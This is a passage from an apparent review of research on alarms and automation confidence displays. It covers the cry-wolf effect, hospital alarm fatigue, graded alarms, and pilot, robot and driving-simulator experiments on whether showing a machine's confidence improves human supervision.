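A smaller share of a monitor's alarms will be true on the road than in a test where failures are more frequent. In the benchmark test of a monitor for missed road users, 15% of the scans contained a miss, and about one alarm in five was true at the more sensitive setting. If only one scan in 1,000 contained a miss, about one alarm in 700 from the same monitor would be true.

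### Acting on alerts and relaxing without them

An alert system affects behaviour when it is silent as well as when it sounds. Joachim Meyer separated the two effects. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to take the action that an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to take no action while there is no alert. (Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly, for any dependence on automation.) In the lane-centring example, compliance affects how many failures the driver catches under amber, and reliance affects how many she catches under green.

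In theory, false alarms should weaken only compliance, and misses should weaken only reliance. A driver who gets many false alerts learns that an alert means little, but she has no new reason to distrust the system when it is silent.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. They had to press a key if the gauge's value left a safe range, which happened in half of the 80 scored trials. One group worked without help, and three had an automated aid that spoke an alert. Students with an imperfect aid knew which kind of error to expect. The last column shows how well people told failures from normal readings, and higher scores are better.

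| Aid | True alerts | False alerts | Failures missed by the aid | Response time to failures | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

Misses did not harm compliance. Participants responded to the miss-prone aid's alerts in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as with the perfect aid. They took 1.69 seconds to respond to true alerts from the aid prone to false alarms. Dixon and colleagues think participants were checking the gauge first. Participants still accepted 35% of that aid's false alarms.

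Dixon and colleagues measured reliance by joystick errors in the seconds before any alert or failure, when someone who relied on the aid could ignore the gauge. The average error was 182 with the miss-prone aid and 243 with the aid prone to false alarms, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the other two groups. False alarms therefore reduced reliance as well as compliance, even though that aid never missed a failure.

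On the gauge task, students did worse with the aid prone to false alarms than with no aid. But each group had only eight people, and the difference in joystick errors between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant. The false-alarm group heard 72 alerts, compared with eight for the group whose aid was prone to misses, so the interruptions may explain some of the harm. People may also notice false alarms more easily than misses and conclude that the aid is generally poor.

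Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had earlier tracked pilots' eyes during simulated drone missions in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew the pilots' attention to the instruments behind the alert and away from their other tasks. Other results are mixed, and some experiments have found that compliance and reliance are largely independent.

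False amber lights could therefore have two opposite effects on a driver. In the earlier example, the driver caught 70% of failures without an indicator. With one that flagged eight failures in ten, she caught only 20% of the unflagged failures, so the indicator helps only if she catches at least 82.5% of the flagged ones. False alarms could easily push her below that. But if they also stop her relaxing under green, she may again catch 70% of the unflagged failures. The indicator would then be less likely to do harm, but it would no longer free her attention.

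### Crying wolf in the laboratory

The cry-wolf effect occurs when people respond to alerts more slowly or less often after many false alarms. Researchers usually trace the term to Breznitz's work from the early 1980s. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) list him among those who demonstrated the effect. They set out to measure how it depends on the share of alarms that are true.

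In the first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did sums to order supplies while an alarm system flagged containers that might be faulty, and they could not check the containers themselves. In every condition, the system flagged 80% of the faulty containers and 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied only the share of containers that were faulty. Raising it from about 5% to about 82% raised the share of alarms that were correct from 10% to 90%.

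By the second half of the experiment, students responded to about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and to almost all of them when 70% or more were true. But individuals differed greatly. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true at most half the time, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 responded to some, and three responded to almost all.

Ignoring the alarms was a sensible choice in this experiment. Students lost the same number of points for either kind of error, so a student whose alarms were mostly false made the most correct decisions by ignoring every one. Ignoring them also left more time for the sums. The penalties are much less equal for a driver or a nurse, so the same behaviour could be a serious mistake.

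In the second experiment, students could check data on the container before deciding, though this took some time. The cry-wolf effect was much smaller. It stayed small when Manzey and colleagues made the check more laborious, but not when they gave the students an additional task. A supervisor who can quickly check whether an alert is true should therefore be less prone to the effect, unless she is busy.

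### Controllers with a radar screen

Air-traffic controllers can check a conflict alert, which warns that two aircraft may soon be too close, against the tracks on their screens. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, studied recordings of the tracks surrounding 495 such alerts in the United States. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58%.

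Controllers at the centres with the most false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that these were true alerts or that responses were slower. A cry-wolf effect would have led controllers to miss more true alerts or respond to them later. Many controllers had changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference paper on the research, also reports that centres with more false alerts did not have more cases of aircraft getting too close to each other. The paper covers only five facilities, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

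The result also conflicts less with the laboratory work than it first appears. At these rates, between 42% and 72% of the conflict alerts were true. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, and slowed down when only 25% were.

Other counts of false alerts are higher. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts were unnecessary in centres that handle cruising aircraft, and 44% in those that handle traffic around airports. For warnings that an aircraft was too low, the figures were 91% and 61%. These estimates relied partly on how often controllers responded, so they can't show whether controllers ignored alerts that mattered. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) reports that 313 of the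 315 conflict alerts recorded over 11 months in West African upper airspace were false. Wickens and colleagues had no data from a centre with such a high false-alert rate, which is closer to what a driver might get from a warning about a rare danger.

Controllers, too, can often understand why a false alert occurred. For example, two aircraft may be converging, but the controller knows that one of them is about to turn. Lees and Lee's study of collision warnings in cars, *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguishes false alarms from unnecessary alarms. False alarms sound at random and make no sense to the driver, while unnecessary alarms sound in situations that the software classes as hazardous but the driver does not. An unnecessary alarm at least gives the driver some evidence that the sensors work. The false alarms in the experiment by Dixon and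 colleagues were random.

The air-traffic data fit this explanation. When a conflict was harder to visualise, controllers relied more on the alerting system but complied with it less. This is a bad sign for confidence signals, because the reason for a low reading often lies inside the machine, where the supervisor can't see it. A car's confidence light might turn amber on a dry, straight road because its network was never trained on that kind of lane marking. The warning could be correct, but the driver would see an ordinary road and no reason for the light.

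### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Alarm fatigue occurs when staff hear too many alarms and become less responsive to them. According to *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality* (2026), studies of intensive care have found that 85% to 99% of alarms are false or clinically insignificant. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites 566 alarm-related patient deaths reported by the US Food and Drug Administration, but these deaths did not necessarily occur because staff had stopped responding after repeated false alarms.

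The reported percentage of false alarms depends heavily on what researchers count as false. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (2024) cites one study in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and 15.3% were false, and another in which only 16.9% of monitoring alarms had a proper trigger. If a patient's oxygen level dips for a few seconds, the alarm is valid because the dip was real, but a nurse does not need to do anything. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (2025) names alarm limits that do not suit the patient's condition as the main cause of false alarms.

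There is less evidence about how staff respond to frequent alarms. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, collected 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. The two busier departments averaged one every 30 seconds. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds for a low-severity one.

Staff took longer to confirm alarms in hours with more alarms, but mainly when the alarms were less serious. An extra 50 alarms an hour was associated with a delay of about 10 seconds for low-severity alarms and less than half a second for high-severity ones. The staff seem to have kept responding to the alarms they considered most urgent. However, the study did not measure how many alarms were false, and staff can confirm an alarm without helping the patient.

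Alarm logs can also make staff look neglectful when they are not. In a neonatal unit, *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* found that nurses were already in the room for 35% of critical alarms, and their own care had probably set off many of these. A nurse who is moving a sensor knows why the monitor is beeping and doesn't need to hurry.

*Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field and finds no agreed definition of alarm fatigue. Some studies measure how tired nurses say they are of alarms, while others measure how quickly they respond, and a nurse could easily feel worn out and still respond quickly. Alarm fatigue is a real complaint about working conditions, but the hospital data, unlike the laboratory experiments, do not isolate the effect of false alarms on responses to true ones.

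One remedy is to reduce false alarms. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* describes a study in which alarm fatigue fell after nurses learned to set alarms for individual patients, which also reduced false alarms. The review adds that nurses often keep the default settings. According to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, others inappropriately switch alarms off, as some drivers do with alerts in their cars.

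### Alarms with more than one level

In 1988, Sorkin and colleagues proposed the likelihood alarm, which also indicates how likely it is that something is wrong. A simple version shows green for normal, amber for a possible fault and red for a probable one. Of the designs in alarm research, the likelihood alarm is the most similar to a confidence display. The original experiment had only four participants, but it suggested that people could use the extra information to divide their attention better.

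Wiczorek and Manzey's *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* tested the idea in 2014 with 60 people and another version of the simulated chemical plant. Half had an ordinary alarm that flagged 68 of every 100 containers. The other half had a graded alarm that flagged the same number, 52 with amber warnings and 16 with red alarms, and 14 of the red alarms were true.

| Behaviour | Ordinary alarm | Graded: amber | Graded: red |
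|---|---|---|---|
| Responded, when they could not check | 67% | 31% | 99% |
| Checked first, when they could | 92% | 92% | 37% |

When participants could not check the containers, those with the graded alarm made fewer wrong decisions. They ignored most amber warnings, so the cry-wolf effect shifted to the amber level, where it did less damage. When participants could check, both groups made equally few mistakes, but the graded alarm saved time because people acted on most red alarms without checking. Whether or not they could check, participants with the graded alarm completed more of the plant's supply orders. They also trusted the system more.

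Graded alarms do not always improve performance. In a follow-up from the same laboratory, they no longer helped when checking became more demanding. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, found that graded alarms led people to make fewer false alarms but not fewer misses. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that three levels of traffic alert helped pilots no more than two. Wiczorek and Manzey question whether that system was a likelihood alarm, because its levels indicated the distance between aircraft.

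A later experiment, also at the Technische Universität Berlin, compared graded alarms with a simpler remedy, an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold. Participants again could not check the containers.

| Alarm | Share of alerts that were true |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, low threshold | 43% |
| Ordinary, high threshold | 69% |
| Three levels | 29% amber, 88% red |
| Four levels | 18% yellow, 50% amber, 88% red |

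The ordinary alarm with the high threshold gave the best results. It missed more faulty containers than the other systems did, but the people using it missed the fewest because they responded to every alarm. The four-level system also beat the ordinary alarm with the low threshold at separating faulty containers from good ones, but the three-level system's advantage was not statistically significant.

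People in effect turned the four levels the designers intended into two. Ten of the 14 participants with that system ignored nearly all the yellow warnings, and half responded to nearly all the amber ones as if they were red. A driver who sees a percentage might likewise pick a number below which she pays attention, and the manufacturer would not know which number.

The researchers doubted that many manufacturers would adopt the higher threshold, since they could be held responsible for the dangers their alarm missed. The experiment also left out the risk that people stop watching for danger themselves, which matters more in a car. Its participants could do nothing about a missed fault because they had no other way of detecting it. A driver can still see the road when the light is green, so the harm from a higher threshold depends on how much less she watches it.

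## Experiments with pilots and robot supervisors shown the machine's confidence

Unlike most of the alarm research, a smaller group of experiments tests confidence signals directly. Participants see an automated system's confidence in its advice or driving, then decide whether to rely on it. Most have been students or online workers, but the most encouraging study used flight instructors.

### Pilots with an icing adviser

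Ice can make an aircraft's wing or tail stall, and the two stalls need nearly opposite movements of the control column. A pilot who acts on the wrong diagnosis can therefore make the stall worse, and during a landing approach she has little altitude in which to recover.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a neural network that helps pilots detect and handle icing. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its current confidence. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, describe the display as a graph that showed whether confidence was high, variable or low.

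The pilots who saw the changing confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice if it wasn't working, which matters most when the aid's advice is wrong. If the aircraft does not recover, the advice may have been wrong or the recovery may need more time. A pilot who knows only the aid's overall reliability has the same reason to persist on every approach, but a pilot who sees that confidence is low can tell that a wrong diagnosis is the more likely explanation.

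The display also had a drawback. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, many pilots said they always rejected low-confidence advice, although some of it was correct. Suppose only two diagnoses are possible and the aid is right 60% of the time when its confidence is low. A pilot with no other evidence should still follow it, because the opposite diagnosis is right only 40% of the time. Rejecting the advice makes sense only if her own diagnoses would be right more than 60% of the time.

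The study had only two groups, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from accurate changes in the display. A moving graph might also have made pilots pay more attention to icing. A third group with a graph that moved at random would have tested this.

### Driving the robot or letting it drive

The 2022 experiment by Conlon and colleagues did include random reports. Its 155 online participants guided a simulated robot across a grid, and could switch between manual and automatic control at any time or abort the mission. The map was dark beyond the range of the robot's sensors. Driving into a crater ended the mission, and when the robot was driving itself, debris could push it onto a neighbouring square.

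Participants started each mission with 5 bonus points. They lost all 5 if the robot fell into a crater, 3 if they aborted and 0.1 for every move they made by hand. The grid was about 30 squares long, so driving the whole way by hand could lose them about as many points as aborting. Letting the robot drive all the way earned more points on average than aborting at the start if its chance of success was above 40%.

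Some participants saw informed reports, which the robot computed by simulating its plan in advance. Others saw a label picked at random from the five, which ranged from "very bad" to "very good". Everyone also completed missions with no report. Separately, some participants had a robot that followed its plan, and the rest had one that chose its moves at random half the time. The participants didn't know which kind of robot or report they had.

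Teams failed significantly less often with informed reports than with none. Conlon and colleagues give the size of the effect as a Cramer's V of 0.22, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1, and call it moderate. But the figures they print for the test imply a smaller effect. For a comparison of two conditions,

*V* = √(χ² / *n*) = √(19.8 / 904) ≈ 0.15,

where χ² is the test statistic and *n* is the number of missions. The test also counts each mission as independent, although each participant completed several, so the evidence is weaker than 904 missions would suggest.

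Participants aborted more missions when they had a report, so at least some of the missions that would otherwise have failed may have been cancelled rather than completed. Aborting makes sense if the robot would have been lost, but it wastes a mission that would have reached its goal. Conlon and colleagues suggest that participants took the report as a sign of how hard the task was.

### How much depended on accurate reports

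Conlon and colleagues left the random reports out of their test of mission outcomes. The comparison therefore shows that informed reports were better than no reports, but not that their accuracy was the reason. Two of the five labels were negative, so random reports would have shown "bad" or "very bad" on about 40% of missions. If these labels made people drive more carefully or take over more often, they could have prevented some failures even with no information about the map.

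The results on sharing control help a little. Conlon and colleagues measured it with

control proportion = (robot's moves − participant's moves) / (robot's moves + participant's moves).

If the robot made 30 moves and the participant made 10, the result is 0.5. It is 1 if the robot made every move and −1 if the participant did. With informed reports, participants drove significantly more after "bad" or "very bad" than after "good" or "very good", although they sometimes let the robot drive after a negative report.

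The pattern also appeared when the analysis included random reports, and participants tended to follow a report whether or not it was accurate. This indirectly suggests that accuracy matters. People who follow whatever label they see will reliably take control on dangerous maps only if the labels are accurate. Random labels will sometimes lead them to drive manually on easy maps and leave the robot in charge on hard ones. Measuring how much accuracy matters would require comparing failures under informed and random reports, with each label appearing equally often in both groups.

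Some of the informed reports may have been wrong too. The robot simulated its normal plan, but the erratic robots departed from that plan half the time. If the simulations ignored this, as the paper's description implies, an erratic robot would have displayed the same confidence as a good one on the same map. In that case, the experiment may have underestimated the value of a correct report.

### Approving or cancelling a delivery

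In another experiment, described by Israelsen and colleagues, 255 online participants supervised the simulated delivery truck. They saw a map of the truck, the gang and the destination, and either approved or cancelled the delivery. Some also saw the truck's outcome assessment, its solver-quality score or both, while a control group saw neither. Participants earned money for successful deliveries, lost a lot if a truck they had approved was captured, and lost a little for cancelling.

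Participants who saw both reports completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups. However, a supervisor who approved every trip would complete the most deliveries and also lose the most trucks to capture. The number of captures would show whether the reports helped people choose between trips or only made them approve more trips.

It is also unclear why the second report, the solver score, helped. A poor plan already lowers the outcome assessment. The solver score shows whether the planner is the cause of a low assessment, but supervisors could not use this to order a better plan, because they could only approve or cancel. They may have found two reports that agreed more convincing than one.

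The same research group later replaced the simulated robot with a physical one, which could reassess its chances of success when its observations differed from its predictions. Participants could see the physical consequences of success and failure. Israelsen and colleagues describe the findings as similar to those of the earlier experiments, which suggests that the benefit isn't limited to online games. The similarity doesn't show whether people did better with updated reports than with a single report at the start.

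### When a calibrated signal adds little

Tatasciore and colleagues found no overall benefit from showing an automated adviser's confidence, even though it was perfectly calibrated. In their experiment, 131 students each chose between two uncrewed vehicles in 200 missions, with help from an adviser that was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and knew that these labels meant it was right 90% and 60% of the time.

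| | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence shown | 88% | 73% |
| Confidence shown, all missions | 89% | 72% |
| "Highly confident" missions | 91% | 64% |
| "Somewhat confident" missions | 87% | 74% |

The students accepted more of both the correct and the wrong advice when the machine's confidence was high, and the gains and losses cancelled out. When its confidence was low, they took longer and reported a higher workload.

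The students also had little room to improve. In practice missions without the adviser, those in the confidence group had chosen the right vehicle 82% of the time. If they had accepted all the highly confident advice and otherwise relied on their own judgment, they would have been right on 90% of the missions with highly confident advice and about 82% of the others, or 86% overall. They actually got about 85% right. The screen showed the information they needed, and they had up to 25 seconds to work through it.

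Showing students how the adviser had reached its recommendation worked better. They decided faster and told correct advice from wrong advice more accurately. The gain in accuracy came from accepting more correct advice, as they became no better at rejecting wrong advice.

Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, gave 41 students much less time, showing them a simulated radar image for one second before an aid displayed 25%, 50% or 75% confidence that the image contained a target. These figures, too, matched how often a target was present. With the clearer images, students reported a target on 34% of trials at the lowest confidence and 77% at the highest. When there was no target, they wrongly reported one 26% of the time at the lowest confidence and 63% at the highest.

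Spain and Bliss see the rise in false alarms as a drawback of the confidence display and compare it to automation bias, in which people follow a machine's cue instead of examining the evidence. But people should report more targets when targets are more likely, even if this means more false alarms on images without one. The published averages suggest that the students relied on the aid too little. At the lowest and highest confidence levels, 25% and 75%, they judged about 17 of 24 clear images correctly. Always answering "no target" at 25% and "target" at 75%, without looking at the images, would have got 18 right at each level. With the poorer images at 25%, students got only about 13 right, compared with 18 under the same rule.

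The aid's reputation also changed how people used its figures. Spain and Bliss described it to some students as highly advanced and to others as obsolete, although both groups received equally accurate advice. When the images were poorer and the aid's confidence was 75%, students who were told it was advanced reported a target on about 20 of 24 trials, compared with about 18 for the other group. A manufacturer's marketing could affect how owners read a confidence display, even an accurate one.

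### What the designs have in common

| Study | People | When they saw the machine's confidence | What they could do | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuirl and Sarter | Instructor pilots | Throughout the approach | Follow the advice, reject it or change course of action | Fewer stalls |
| Conlon and colleagues | Online workers | Before the mission | Drive, let the robot drive or abort | Fewer failures, more aborted missions |
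| Delivery study | Online workers | Before the delivery | Approve or cancel | More completed deliveries |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | Students | With each recommendation | Accept or reject | No overall change |

Seeing the machine's confidence seems to have helped people most when it gave them information they could not easily work out themselves. Robot operators could not see the craters beyond the sensors' range, and delivery supervisors could not realistically simulate hundreds of chases in their heads. Students choosing a vehicle, who seem to have benefited less, could check the adviser's arithmetic. This comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks also differed in difficulty, time pressure and rewards.

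Expertise may matter as well, but these experiments can't separate its effect from that of the task, because none of the four studies gave the same signal to experts and novices. Flight instructors already know how to recover from a stall, so they can act on a warning that the diagnosis may be wrong. A novice who receives the same warning may not know what else to try.

The timing of a report limits what a supervisor can do with it. A robot's operator who sees a "bad" rating before a mission can expect trouble, but she doesn't know where the craters are. She can drive the whole way, which takes more effort, or guess when to take over. The pilots could compare the aid's current confidence with how the aircraft was responding, and they were already flying it, unlike a driver who has stopped watching the road.

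### Better decisions without higher trust

None of these experiments found that confidence information greatly increased reported trust. In the robot study by Conlon and colleagues, participants rated the robot as slightly more capable and slightly more reliable with informed reports than with no reports, but neither difference was statistically significant. The quality of the robot's driving had a far larger effect, about one standard deviation on each scale. Supervisors of the delivery truck reported slightly higher trust when they saw both reports. In the study by Tatasciore and colleagues, the confidence display had no reliable effect on trust.

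If a robot is good on some maps and bad on others, an accurate report should raise trust on the first and lower it on the second, so a small change in average trust is not necessarily a failure. Israelsen and colleagues similarly interpret the small rise in trust in the delivery study as a sign that supervisors' expectations matched what the truck could do on a difficult task.

The questionnaires were also poorly suited to detecting such changes. Conlon and colleagues asked about trust only after a set of four missions, so a participant who distrusted the robot on two maps and trusted it on the other two had to give one answer for all four. They also suggest that people may have rated the robot's driving rather than its ability to assess itself. McGuirl and Sarter's measure was more useful because they could compare the pilots' estimates of the aid's accuracy with its actual accuracy.

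## Driving-simulator experiments with uncertainty displays

A driver in an automated car may be watching a film when the car's confidence drops, so a confidence display has to bring her attention back to the road before it can help her. The flight instructors who did better with a confidence display were already flying the aircraft when they needed it. Researchers test in-car displays in driving simulators, where they can make the automation fail at a chosen moment without hurting anyone. They usually give the driver another task, then measure where she looks, how soon she takes over and how close she comes to a crash.

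Time to collision, a common measure of closeness, is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. A car 60 metres from a stopped lorry and approaching it at 20 metres per second has a time to collision of 3 seconds. The lowest value during a manoeuvre shows how close the car came to crashing.

### Safer takeovers

Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, describe two experiments from 2013 that found benefits from showing a car's uncertainty. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath put a schematic face with an uncertain expression in the instrument cluster when the situation was unclear. Drivers with this symbol kept a longer time to collision. Helldin and colleagues used a column of seven bars. Drivers with the bars looked away from the road and worked on other tasks for longer than drivers without them, but took over control faster.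 Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, a University of Toronto master's thesis, adds that a red marker at the second bar showed where the automation's performance was no longer guaranteed.

In Kunze and colleagues' experiment, 34 participants each spent 20 minutes on a simulated motorway in a car that drove itself at 70 miles per hour, while they searched for targets on a tablet fixed to the centre console. Visibility changed in four steps between about a kilometre and about 90 metres. Half the participants had a display that showed an animated heartbeat and its rate, which rose from 50 beats per minute in clear air to 140 in the thickest fog. The researchers chose a heartbeat rather than a face because people's hearts beat faster under stress, and because small differences between facial expressions are hard to read.

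The car failed once, at the end of the drive. A vehicle had stopped in the car's lane, another was passing on the right, and a takeover request sounded 7 seconds before the car would have crashed.

| Measure | With heartbeat | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Highest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Time from request to first response | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |
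| Effort reported, on a 7-point scale | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The difference in response time was not statistically significant, but the other three differences were. Drivers with the heartbeat did not react noticeably faster to the request, but they then swerved less abruptly and kept further from danger. They may have used the time before the request to learn what was around them. When the request sounded, the stopped vehicle was about 220 metres away, more than twice as far as anyone could see. At 70 miles per hour, it would have come into view less than 3 seconds before impact. A driver who already knew about the car on her right would not have had to discover it in that time.

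Each group had only 17 drivers, and each driver took over once. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 2.1 seconds for the gain in time to collision, so the true benefit could be large or close to nothing.

### Confidence or just more warning?

The heartbeat display had been at its maximum for 40 seconds when the takeover request sounded, whereas drivers without the display had only the request's 7 seconds of warning. The experiment therefore can't show whether drivers benefited from seeing the car's uncertainty or just from being alerted early. A plain message telling them to watch the road might have worked as well.

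Both groups could see the fog, but drivers without the heartbeat display did not significantly change their trust or their work on the tablet as the fog thickened. Among drivers with the display, trust fell by about 16 percentage points from each level of fog to the next, and they solved fewer search tasks. Most drivers probably don't know that fog interferes with an automated car's lidar because water droplets scatter its laser pulses. The display may have helped drivers connect the weather to the car's abilities, although they could also have learned this from the researchers' introduction to the display before the drive.

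Hopkins directly compared a continuous display with a takeover request. She recruited 36 drivers aged 25 to 30 who had never used adaptive cruise control or lane keeping. Seventeen saw a seven-bar display like Helldin's, but on the windscreen, and 19 saw a takeover request with a picture of hands on a steering wheel. Everyone also drove without either display.

The car failed in two ways. At a junction, it followed the edge of the road into a turning lane instead of going straight on. Hopkins had taught drivers about this weakness, and they could see the junction coming. On other drives, the car veered off a straight road for no visible reason. The table gives the share of drivers who took over before the failure began.

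| Group and display | At the junction | On the straight road |
|---|---|---|
| Request group, no display | 5% | 0% |
| Request group, with request | 37% | 41% |
| Bars group, no display | 18% | 0% |
| Bars group, with bars | 94% | 82% |

The bars brought takeovers forward by about 2 seconds more than the request did, compared with driving without a display. But the bars began to fall at least 26 seconds before the failure, whereas the request came 6 seconds before it. Every fall also ended in a failure. Hopkins says the comparison is unfair because the bars gave drivers longer to prepare. She had also told drivers with the bars that they could take over before the bars reached the red line if they thought it necessary.

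The drivers' timing suggests that the early fall in the bars had less effect than it might seem. Both displays gave the same loud beep 6 seconds before the failure. On average, drivers with the bars put their hands on the wheel about 5 seconds before the failure and took over about 3 seconds before it. A typical driver therefore seems to have let the bars fall for 20 seconds and acted only after the beep. The two groups did not differ significantly in when they put their hands on the wheel. Perhaps the falling bars made drivers more willing to switch the automation off once they heard the beep.

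At the junction, drivers with the bars also steered more smoothly than drivers with the request, but on the straight road the bars had no significant advantage. Drivers who looked up at the junction could see what was about to go wrong, while those on the straight road saw nothing unusual and had to wait. An early warning may help more when the driver can see the reason for it.

### No failure came while confidence was high

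In both Kunze's and Hopkins's experiments, the display showed its highest or near-highest level of uncertainty whenever the car failed. According to the inequality in the theory section, an indicator helps only if its gain from flagged failures outweighs its loss from unflagged ones. These experiments measured the gain but could not measure the loss, because they included no unflagged failures.

To measure the loss, Hopkins would have had to make the car veer off the straight road while all seven bars were full. Without a display, drivers took over about 1.2 seconds after that failure began. If they had taken 2 seconds with seven full bars showing, the display would have made a confident error more dangerous, and researchers could have weighed that harm against the benefit of the earlier takeovers. Kunze and colleagues could have run a similar test by stopping a vehicle ahead in clear air,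 with the heartbeat at 50 and no takeover request.

The failure in Kunze's experiment was not silent either. The car sounded a takeover request, so its software had detected that it could not continue. The experiment shows that adding an uncertainty display can work better than a takeover request alone, at least when the car detects its problem well in advance.

### Where drivers look

Without a test in which the automation fails while the display shows high confidence, the best clue to the possible harm is how closely drivers watch the road when displayed confidence is high. Drivers in Helldin's study spent longer looking away when they had the confidence bars. This is efficient if the bars always fall before a failure, but dangerous if the automation can fail while the bars are still high.

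Kunze's drivers did not relax in the same way. Even without fog, those with the heartbeat display solved fewer search tasks than those without it, apparently because they kept checking it. When fog set in, the share of their gaze on the road rose by 22 percentage points, and the share on the tablet fell by about as much. But before the takeover request, 12% of their gaze went to the heartbeat in the instrument cluster, which took their eyes off the road. Kunze and colleagues suggest displays that drivers can notice from the corner of the eye.

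A head-up display, which projects images into the driver's view of the road, might reduce this drawback. Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, tested one with 215 people, far more than in the other experiments. The simulated car was at Level 3, and participants watched short documentaries on a semi-transparent screen that seemed to float above the road. They also had to press a button whenever they saw a certain roadside sign.

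One group had only the video. A second group also had wing-shaped bars beside the video that grew and changed from green through yellow to red as uncertainty rose. For a third group, the words "check environment" replaced the picture when uncertainty was very high, while the sound continued. The fourth group had both the bars and the interruptions.

| Group | Time looking at the video, whole drive | Time looking at it when uncertainty was low or medium |
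|---|---|---|
| Video only | 473 s | 430 s |
| Bars | 512 s | 465 s |
| Interruptions | 376 s | 352 s |
| Bars and interruptions | 355 s | 332 s |

People shown only the bars watched the video for 39 seconds longer than people shown no uncertainty information, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 48 seconds less to 126 seconds more. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the bars reduced attention to the road, but it gives no sign that they increased it.

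Gerber and colleagues also made a video showing each group's gaze as patches of colour moving over the road scene. The group with the bars alone was slow to look at other road users and became slower over time. When a pedestrian seemed about to step into the road near the end of the drive, this group was clearly late to look at him. This evidence is weaker than the viewing times, because one researcher identified the patterns by watching the video repeatedly, and he could see which display each group had.

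Gerber and colleagues think the bars left people to decide whether to stop watching something they enjoyed, a decision they were bad at making. Another possibility is the cry-wolf effect. The journey was a recording of a car driven by a human, so no failure ever followed a red bar. The readings came from eighteen specialists rather than a car's software. The specialists had watched the recording and turned a mouse wheel to rate how complex or unstable each moment seemed. Participants may have learned that red meant busy traffic, which the car always handled.

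The interruptions were more effective. They reduced viewing even while the video was playing normally, and participants kept glancing at the road in a regular rhythm after the picture returned. Participants did not rate the system as less usable or remember significantly less of the documentaries, but they also didn't spot significantly more of the roadside signs. More glances at the road could plausibly make takeovers safer, but Gerber and colleagues did not measure takeovers.

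### What drivers know about the scene

Looking at the road is only the first step towards situation awareness. Most of these researchers use the engineer Mica Endsley's definition, in which a person with situation awareness perceives what is around her, understands what it means and can predict what will happen next. For example, a driver might see a parked car, realise that someone is sitting in it and expect it to pull out.

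Kunze and colleagues tested this awareness directly. Midway through the drive, they set up traffic similar to that in the later takeover, then froze the simulation, blanked the screens and asked four questions about the surroundings. Drivers with the heartbeat display answered 68% correctly, compared with 49% for the others. The difference was statistically significant, but the significance test treated all 136 answers as independent although they came from only 34 people, so it overstates the strength of the evidence.

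Other researchers asked drivers to rate their own awareness. This is easier, but a driver who didn't notice a cyclist doesn't know it, and may give herself a high rating. In Hopkins's experiment, the takeover request raised drivers' ratings on the junction drives, but the bars had no significant effect. This is odd if the ratings measure what drivers know, because the bars showed more information for longer.

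### Missing boxes and wrong paths

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) had 48 drivers, all with some knowledge of driver assistance, supervise a simulated Level 2 car through six silent failures each. In one, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle. In another, the car approached roadworks in plain view.

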